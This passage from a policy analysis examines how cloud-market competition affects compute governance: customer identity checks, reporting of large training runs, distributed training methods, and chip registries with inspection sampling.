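Some commenters on an earlier outline of the proposal thought malicious users were too savvy for identity checks to catch. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supports the proposal's aim but calls the proposed solutions ineffective. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on a wide range of businesses and on users' privacy.

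AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not enacted in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*), and Ramzanali asked Congress that September to have it completed. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. Its identity checks rest on a January 2021 presidential order, but its duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked.

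California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have applied to far fewer companies. It covered operators of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose. It would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly. A small cloud would have had no such duties, but it could not have hosted the largest training runs.

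The Remote Access Security Act addresses a gap in export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls the shipment of advanced chips to Chinese companies but has traditionally not treated renting out the same chips as an export. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the bill would let the bureau regulate remote access, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The power would apply where use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The bill does not create an identity check, but a provider could hardly obey a licence rule without knowing who its customers were.

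The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. Its definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow, according to the IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Senate has not passed either version, and several lawmakers want to attach the bill and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If neither version passes Congress before the current term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

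Meanwhile, the bureau issued its own rule. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability. To show that it did not know, the sender must get information about the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre won't provide this, the sender is presumed to have known, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

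The bureau's power to do this is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. A court might agree. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule.

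The rule's text does not cover chips installed in the United States. It also screens for customers with ties to particular countries, so an American company preparing a dangerous training run would not be examined. The same is largely true of the 2024 proposal. Only SB 1047 and Egan and Heim's scheme would have required providers to check large AI developers regardless of nationality.

### Trying one provider after another

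The claim that more providers means weaker checks can be put in numbers. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of accepting a customer it should refuse, its errors are independent of other providers' errors, and the customer may apply to all of them. With *n* providers, the chance that at least one accepts the customer is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

For three providers this is 1 − 0.857, or about 14%, and for thirty it is 1 − 0.215, or about 79%. The 5% error rate is illustrative, but any fixed rate produces the same pattern. The result depends heavily on the other assumptions.

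| Assumption | 3 providers | 30 providers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, customer may try everyone | 14% | 79% |
| Only three providers have enough chips | 14% | 14% |
| Most errors are common to all providers | 7% | 30% |
| Half of all refusals bar the customer everywhere | 9% | 10% |

A provider's capacity matters most for the largest customers. A training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s, if the chips achieve 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A provider with 2,000 chips cannot host that run, however careless its identity checks are. Egan and Heim cited a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run at the time. Most of these data centres belonged to US technology companies, and only a minority held AI chips.

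This protection is weaker for customers who need less compute. The limit in the November rule, 758 H100s, fills 95 ordinary servers, which many neoclouds could supply. At the same efficiency, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly a fortieth of the larger run. Having many providers is therefore a more serious problem for export controls, which cover fairly small amounts of compute, than for checks on frontier developers.

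Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because providers consult the same company registries and sanctions lists. A well-made shell company that deceives one provider may deceive them all. The third row of the table assumes a 4% chance that the customer deceives every provider. Otherwise, each provider has about a 1% chance of being deceived independently, which keeps the error rate at any one provider at 5%. Under these assumptions, adding providers raises the risk that the customer gets through by less than it would if errors were independent, and adding checks also lowers that risk by less.

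Providers may also differ in how well they check customers. If 29 providers each miss a bad customer 1% of the time and a thirtieth does so 50% of the time, a bad customer who tries all 30 gets through 63% of the time. Bringing the careless provider up to the standard of the others cuts this to 26%. In this example, a regulator would gain more from finding the careless provider than from reducing the number of careful ones.

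Refusals also leave evidence. If each provider had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a bad customer, and the customer could keep trying new providers, it would be refused 19 times on average before one accepted it. If each refusal has an even chance of barring the customer everywhere, its chance of ever being accepted stays below 10%, no matter how many providers there are. Egan and Heim want providers to share information for this reason, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. Refused customers can also return under another name, so the value of sharing depends on how well providers check who owns each customer.

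A customer might instead divide its work to stay below the threshold at each provider. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a company that uses 4 × 10^24 at each of three clouds exceeds the limit in total but triggers no check. Lower egress fees and compatible systems could make this easier. Checking identity when a customer opens an account, as the 2024 proposal would require, avoids this weakness.

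Few of the competition remedies under discussion would increase the number of providers, *n*. Splitting AWS in two would add one, which in the simple model raises the risk from 14% with three providers to 19% with four. Dozens of neoclouds already rent out AI chips, so a KYC scheme has to cover many sellers whatever competition authorities decide.

### Who checks when capacity is resold

Computing capacity may pass through several firms before anyone trains a model on it. For example, a neocloud might own 10,000 H100s and lease them all to a hyperscaler, which sells the capacity to an AI developer. The neocloud can switch the chips off, but only the hyperscaler knows who the developer is, because it has the developer's contract and payment details. If a law requires "the provider" to check the customer's identity without saying which firm that is, each may assume the other has done it.

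The 2024 proposal would settle this by contract. A US reseller would count as a provider, so the hyperscaler would be responsible for checking the developer. A small reseller could adopt the checking procedures of the company it buys from. A US provider could do business with foreign resellers only if they ran equivalent checks, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that they did not. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would not count as US providers.

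Under that arrangement, only the firm that sells to the final customer checks its identity, however long the chain is. A stricter law could require every firm in the chain to check the final customer. If two checks were independent and each failed 5% of the time, both would fail 0.25% of the time. Adding firms to the chain would then strengthen oversight, because the customer would have to pass every check, whereas a customer shopping around needs only one provider to accept it. The gain would be smaller if the second firm relied on the first firm's paperwork.

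The November rule partly addresses the problem by requiring the chip seller to obtain the data centre's customer screening. It also covers access through intermediaries and later changes in use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The INF Tech case shows why the seller's knowledge matters. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal was worth about $100 million and covered 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found the Chinese customer. That much hardware is about seven times the new limit, so today the seller would need a licence if it knew about the customer. The legal status of such rentals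 was unsettled at the time, and INF Tech needed only one willing operator, so it did not have to search through thirty clouds for a careless one.

A chip maker can also impose conditions on clouds. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, CNBC reported in November 2026 that Nvidia has told customers it will not sell to firms that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This is much looser than the November rule, since a cloud with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition. But it shows that a large supplier can set terms for many clouds at once.

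### How banks do it, and what checks cost

Anti-money-laundering law relies on thousands of institutions. US banks must identify their customers and the customers' beneficial owners, assess risks, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces these duties on large and small institutions. The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards and publicly lists countries with weak safeguards, so that banks elsewhere know to take more care.

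According to Egan and Heim's history, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the authorities fined the Bank of Boston, then the largest bank in New England, $500,000. Reporting rose sharply across the industry, and customers became more evasive. Many had learned to split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime.

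This history suggests that a KYC scheme can fail for lack of enforcement even when the firms are large, and that penalising one firm can change the behaviour of many. It does not show whether small banks check their customers less well than large ones. The number of reports and the money spent also do not measure how many launderers the checks stop. The comparison with compute is imperfect too, because a launderer can use many small accounts, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips in one place for months.

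Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, including funding for 350 staff, so most of the cost falls on the institutions themselves.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal gives much smaller figures for the cloud. The Bureau estimated that a provider would spend about $11,000 once, on reading the rule and designing its checks. Its figures for checking new accounts, updating the procedures and certifying them add up to between $10,500 and $82,000 a year, excluding the cost of dealing with foreign resellers. The estimate allows 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, for each new account. That might be enough to verify an ordinary foreign business, but tracing owners who hide behind several companies would take far longer.

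The bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low estimate covers a core group of cloud providers. The high estimate adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, though the bureau thought most of them did not resell cloud services. About 99% of those resellers have 500 employees or fewer. A rule for all cloud accounts could therefore require the government to supervise many small companies, whereas a rule limited to the largest clusters would cover few enough providers to inspect individually.

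## Reporting of large training runs when work is spread over several providers

Officials use reports of how much computation went into training a model as a rough guide to what the model may be able to do. When a developer trains a model on several clouds, each provider can count only the computation done on its own chips, while the developer can count all of it. Using more providers therefore makes the providers' reports less complete, but not the developer's.

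### How a provider estimates a customer's computation

Heim and colleagues call this estimate compute accounting. In its simplest form, the provider multiplies the chip-hours on the bill by the chips' peak speed and by their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. The threshold for identity checks also starts from billed chip-hours.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. If the chips ran constantly at their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 1.0 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, they would perform about 4.1 × 10^25. H100s are twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so both figures double if the customer trains in 8-bit. Someone who saw only the bill could tell that the customer probably used more than 10^25 operations, but not whether it used more than 10^26.

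Small differences in assumptions change the estimate of how many chips a training run needs. Heim and colleagues wrote that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At peak 16-bit speed, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so 38,000 chips would be enough.

Hardware measurements can narrow the range. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, but reading the counters may require a tool from the chip maker. Power consumption shows whether a server is busy, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Network data show which servers exchange information and so may be training the same model. Traffic in and out of the cluster can suggest that machines elsewhere are taking part.

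Providers can also try to tell training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, produces regular traffic between them and sends little data over the internet. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues describe, software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers vary more. At 95% accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 jobs would still get about 50 wrong, which may be too many if each mistake could lead to a report to the government.

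Without the customer's code and data, a provider cannot see what the computation produced. The customer might have used the 20,000 chips to train one large model or forty small ones. It might also have continued training a model that it began on another cloud, in which case the provider's count leaves out the earlier work. Some recent chips have protected areas that could let a customer prove facts the provider cannot otherwise check, such as which safety tests the customer ran, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

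### Who has to report

Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Their reports had to include how they protected the finished model from theft and how it did in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Cloud providers were to report large training runs by foreign customers, but not by American ones.

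President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended these federal duties. The main laws that now use a computation threshold all place their duties on the developer.

| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations | developer | details of training, security and safety tests | revoked |
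| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations a second in one data centre | owner | location and total computing power | revoked |
| Executive Order 14110, foreign customers | 10^26 operations | cloud provider | report of the customer's training run | revoked; the rule to apply it was only proposed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | developer | notice to the European Commission within two weeks | in force |
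| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | developer | published safety information, reports of serious incidents | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | developer | similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning the provider of the model, not of the compute.) SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a compute threshold mainly to decide which models they cover, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law gives regulators advance notice of large training runs.

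These laws count the computation used to train a model wherever it took place, and cloud competition remedies do not change that. The EU threshold applies to the cumulative total, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer trains one model using 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three clouds, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above all three thresholds, just as it would be if the developer had used a single cloud.

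The number of clouds matters once someone has to check the developer's figure. Executive Order 14110 did not specify how officials would do this, and Heim and colleagues suggested that compute providers could help. If the developer used one cloud, an official could compare its report with one set of billing records. If it used five, the official would need five sets and some assurance that there was no sixth provider. Records from a cloud the developer owns would be a weaker check, since both share an interest in what is reported.

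Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that it will be hard to spot a training run divided among several clouds unless the providers share information. This is a problem for any rule that relies on each provider to notice when a customer passes the threshold. A reporting duty on the developer still applies to a divided run, but the authorities may not find out if the developer breaks it.

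### The ten-provider argument

Heim and colleagues argue that dividing a large run this way is harder than it sounds. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If a government sets its threshold slightly above the largest existing models, the next generation will exceed it roughly tenfold. A developer would then need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Every provider would need enough chips to host its share of the run, and the developer would have to keep all of them from noticing. A single provider that hosts the whole run across several of its own sites can add up the work fairly easily.

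The number ten comes from dividing the size of the run by the threshold, so it changes with either. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size Epoch AI estimates for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, divides into five parts with a threshold of 10^26 and fifty with a threshold of 10^25. The table assumes that each part runs for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Threshold at each provider | Parts in a run of 5 × 10^26 | Parts in a run of 5 × 10^27 | H100s needed for each part |
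|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 5 | 50 | about 29,000 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 500 | about 2,900 |

Five companies that rent out AI chips (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave) each have far more than 29,000 of them, though much of that capacity is already under contract. The argument therefore fails for a run of this size and a threshold of 10^26 in today's concentrated market, before any competition remedy adds a provider.

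Lowering the threshold to 10^25 raises the number of providers needed from five to fifty. The run takes about 146,000 H100s in either case, so each provider needs only a tenth as many chips and more companies qualify. Fifty contracts would still be much harder to arrange than five, and more likely to attract attention. The lower threshold therefore strengthens the argument, but by less than the tenfold increase in providers suggests.

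Larger runs also make it harder to avoid reporting by splitting the work among providers. If the threshold stays at 10^26 operations and the largest runs grow tenfold, a developer would need fifty providers with 29,000 H100s each to keep every provider's share from exceeding it. As with identity checks, the growth of neoclouds could add far more providers of that size than splitting AWS would.

However, as algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a model may be dangerous while still below a fixed threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want governments to review the threshold regularly and consider other signs of risk, such as the kind of data used in training.

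### Training across distant sites

The ten-provider argument also relies on the technical difficulty of getting the parts of a divided run to work together on one model. Heim and colleagues assumed in 2024 that this required chips in the same place. Since then, engineers have made it easier to train across distant sites.

In ordinary training, every site works out how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should change after each batch of data. The sites then combine their results before continuing, which requires sending a lot of data between them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

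Low-communication methods reduce the number of exchanges. In a method called DiLoCo, each of *M* sites starts with the same copy of the model, θ, and trains it separately for a set number of steps. Site *m* then has a slightly different copy, θ_m. The system averages the changes,

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θ_m),

and uses the result to update the shared model, which every site copies before starting the next round. If the sites exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of 100. Engineers can reduce it further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to fewer digits.

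But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same computation. Epoch AI reports that training at eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as an ordinary run to produce an equally good model.

The largest model trained over the internet by early 2026 appears to be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants took part during the run, with up to 20 contributing to each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, over connections limited to 500 megabits a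 second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model.

That percentage measures how busy the chips were, not how much the model learned. On common tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in ordinary data centres on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on a test of general knowledge and lower on several tests of common-sense reasoning. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

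Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind in both model size and computation, but the claim is less clear for computation because Epoch AI had already put the largest earlier runs of this kind at up to 6 × 10^23 operations.

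Google has tested related methods on its own hardware. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into groups that continue training when another group slows down or fails. Training with eight groups used roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced models of up to 9 billion parameters that did about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million unreliable chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a more conventional system. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the largest took about 3 × 10^22 operations, so they don't establish that frontier-scale models trained this way would perform as well as conventionally trained ones.

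Companies with private fibre-optic links don't need to reduce traffic this much. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, but neither company has published the distances between its sites. In 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 operations spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, along 4,800 kilometres of cable. Neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI calculates that training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data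 centres. Nobody has built such a system. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough electricity, because one campus is simpler to run.

### Does a large run still need a large site?

These results weaken the assumption that a frontier model comes from a single site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further, calling the assumption of central, identifiable training sites "increasingly fragile" because low-communication methods could let developers train over ordinary internet connections. It warns that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade. But training over the internet affects oversight differently from training at several large sites.

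Kryś and colleagues call a training run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across several sites, and "decentralised" if many participants contribute chips without a central coordinator. Frontier developers have so far used distributed runs, and their sites are still very large. Officials would have more sites to inspect, but each would be hard to overlook. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's calculation would draw 300 megawatts and perform about 6 × 10^20 operations a second. That is six times the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, so the owner would have had to report every site.

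Training over the internet is a more serious challenge to reporting by site or by provider. Twenty participants with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, and no cluster rule would cover them. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but thought it unlikely that these runs would reach frontier scale this decade. To get there, organisers would need far more chips than any of these projects has attracted so far.

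Decentralized training runs could pass a legal threshold much sooner than they could catch up with the frontier, because the thresholds stay fixed while the frontier moves. Covenant-72B used about 1/21 of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 1/210 of that needed to reach the American thresholds of 10^26. At 20-fold annual growth, a successor would pass the EU threshold in about a year and the American ones in less than two, though such growth may not last. Epoch AI calculates that a network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is enough to pass the EU threshold but not the American ones.

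A reporting duty on the developer would still work if a company organises the run, as Covenant AI did, but would be much harder to apply if no one were in charge. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for it. Cloud competition remedies have little to do with this problem, since decentralised training networks also use chips outside the large clouds.

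The efficiency losses also affect the ten-provider argument. If Epoch AI's figure for eight sites follows a steady trend, splitting a run among more providers increases the total computation, so even more providers are needed. The run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then need about eight providers instead of five at a threshold of 10^26, and about 130 instead of fifty at 10^25. This is a rough extrapolation, and Google's results suggest the loss may be smaller with newer methods.

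### Developers that already use several clouds

A provider can see only part of a training run even if nobody is trying to avoid a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several clouds. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It was adding suppliers while the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI chips was rising.

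A 100-day run of 10^26 operations needs 29,000 H100s, less than 2% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Any of OpenAI's main suppliers could therefore host such a run. The size of a supplier's contract alone would not show whether one had taken place, because much of the capacity goes to inference and experiments.

Suppose a developer trains the base model on one cloud with 6 × 10^25 operations, then improves it through reinforcement learning on another with 5 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above California's threshold of 10^26, but the share each provider saw is below it. The developer may have chosen the second cloud simply because it had chips available.

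Reinforcement learning also makes it harder for a provider to recognize training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts the model based on how those attempts score. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can run on different machines from those that update the model. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet, this inference used four times as much compute as the training itself. A provider that hosted only the inference might reasonably conclude that its customer was serving users.

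Lower egress fees and better connections between clouds would make it more common to spread a training run over several providers. The effect should be small for runs above 10^26 operations, which take about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Developers with that much to spend can already negotiate with several clouds. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million at the same price. More companies can afford that, and the cost of moving data may still keep some of them with one provider. If competition remedies make provider records less complete, the change is therefore more likely to show up near the EU threshold of 10^25 operations than near the American thresholds of 10^26.

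## Tracking chips when there are many owners

Chip tracking counts hardware, so it works no matter how customers divide their jobs among clouds. Governments could use a registry of sales and transfers, physical inspections, or location checks built into the chips or their software. With more owners, governments mainly have more sites to inspect and more firms to vet.

### A registry that starts at the factory

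In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a system for checking that nobody secretly trains a large model in breach of agreed rules. The system would include a directory of who owns each data-centre AI chip. An international group of governments would monitor the factories and count the chips as they are made. The factories send finished wafers, the silicon discs that hold many chips, to other plants for cutting and packaging. If any chips went missing on the way, the last firm to hold them would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique number to that owner, who would have to report any later resale or damage.

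The count is feasible because chip production is concentrated. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, and governments could detect a new one by tracking sales of lithography equipment. Packaging plants are less concentrated, so the design requires secure transport between them. Cloud competition remedies don't affect any of these firms. A count at the factory would also include the chips Google designs for itself, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales.

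More owners could mean more transfers for a chip registry to record. A hyperscaler that keeps its chips until they wear out needs only two entries, one when they arrive and one when it scraps them. If small clouds trade used chips or sell them in a bankruptcy, each sale adds an entry that somebody may forget or falsify. If one transfer in a hundred goes unrecorded, about 1% of entries will be wrong after every chip has changed hands once, and about 3% after three times. But a customer who moves from AWS to a rival adds no entries, because no chips change owner, and splitting AWS in two would require one very large update.

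Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands had been sold and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Epoch AI estimates a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a registry started today would have to rely on owners' declarations for a very large stock. Inspectors would then need to check those declarations.

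### How many chips an inspector has to check

In Shavit's design, an inspector picks chips at random from the directory, asks to see them, and checks their serial numbers to find out whether the owners still have them. The inspector either visits the data centre or has the servers brought to a neutral site, which may suit owners who don't want outsiders in their buildings.

Suppose 1% of all registered chips are missing. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

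1 − 0.99^*n*.

This reaches 95% at 299 checks. The formula does not include the number of owners or the total number of chips, provided that total is large. However, inspectors have to deal with more owners when the chips are spread among more of them. If 200 owners have equal numbers of chips, 299 random checks reach on average 200 × (1 − 0.995^299), or about 155 owners.

| | 5 equal owners | 200 equal owners |
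|---|---|---|
| Checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, if 1% of all chips are missing | 299 | 299 |
| Owners these checks reach, on average | 5 | about 155 |
| Checks per owner reached | about 60 | about 2 |
| Checks for the same assurance about each owner separately | 1,495 | 59,800 |

With 200 owners, an inspector may travel to a site to check only two chips. Choosing 20 owners at random and checking 15 chips at each would save money with about the same number of checks, but inspectors would probably miss the missing chips if they all belong to a few dishonest firms. If two of the 200 owners are missing all their chips and the rest are missing none, 1% of all chips are missing, but inspectors have only a 19% chance of choosing at least one of the two firms. Bringing servers to a central site would avoid much of the travel and still allow a random sample from all owners' chips.

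The example exaggerates the difference because the number of visits depends on the number of sites, not owners. Each of the five hyperscalers runs many data centres. If a regulator split one hyperscaler into two companies and kept each site whole, there would be one more owner but no more sites to visit.

The last row of the table describes a more demanding goal, which is to detect a 1% loss from any single owner. With 200 equal owners, that loss is about 1,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200,000 for a 1% loss from the world's stock. Detecting it takes 299 checks at every owner. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so a yearly round of checks would need about 60 inspectors for 200 owners and two for five owners.

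The size of loss that checks should be able to detect depends on what the missing chips could do. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations are roughly 0.15% of the world's stock. Detecting a loss of that size with 95% probability takes about 2,100 checks. Two or three inspectors could do that in a year, but the 100-day run might finish before they do.

### Catching a training run instead of a missing chip

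An owner could also keep every chip in place and use some of them for a forbidden training run. To detect this, Shavit wants each chip's built-in software to save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints with the owner's account of what it had trained. This would require changes to the chips' software, and Shavit presents several steps as unsolved research problems.

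Let *q* be the share of an owner's chips that take part in the run, *f* the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day and *T* the length of both the run and the inspection period in days. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors must check at least

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

chips in each period. Shavit uses a 90% probability, one fingerprint every ten days and a period of 30 days. If the limit is about 10^25 operations, the part of a run beyond the limit takes at least 3,800 H100s for 30 days. (The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, since a fingerprint from the first half would not prove a violation.) For an owner with 100,000 H100s, *q* is 3.8% and inspectors must check about 63 chips a month.

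Shavit's table gives 771 checks a year for an owner with 100,000 chips and about 77,200 for an owner with ten million. A hundred owners with 100,000 chips each therefore need about as many checks in total as one owner with all ten million.

This holds only if inspectors cover every owner. Suppose a hundred owners each lend 38 chips to a shared run. An inspector who audits one owner has about a 2% chance of catching the run. Auditing all hundred at the same rate brings the chance back to 90%. To deal with such pooling, Shavit proposes treating all owners as one large owner and sampling from the world's entire stock of chips.

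Shavit calculates that this would take about 232,000 checks a year and 232 inspectors for ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active nuclear inspectors in 2021. The assumed stock of chips equals 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's total was lower at the end of 2025, but it had tripled that year, and at the same pace it would have passed 30 million in the first half of 2026. For a fixed limit, the number of checks grows in proportion to the world's computing power, so industry growth adds far more work than dividing the same chips among more owners.

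### Checking location from a distance

A location check uses a signal's travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in a known place within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

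Nvidia's version is called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's servers sends readings on temperature, power, faults and use to an Nvidia service, but the system cannot switch a chip off. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that response times to Nvidia's servers could indicate which country a chip was in. On the two newest generations of chips, the system also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

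The software began as a voluntary product. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator could decline to install it. Nvidia has since required some customers to use it. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives Nvidia leverage over them. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the system so that it could verify the identity and location of their chips during US government audits.

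Having many owners is a modest problem for this method. The same program runs on every server, and a chip maker whose products are scarce can impose it on two hundred small cloud providers as easily as on five. The chip maker's leverage comes from concentration in chip design, not in cloud services. That leverage would weaken if cloud providers could easily buy comparable chips from a supplier that didn't require the program.

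TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence monitors just over 100,000 chips, still a small share of the many millions in use. Nvidia has not given a timetable for the new requirement or said what happens to a cloud that refuses. Nvidia is also checking its own customers, so it loses sales if it finds something wrong.

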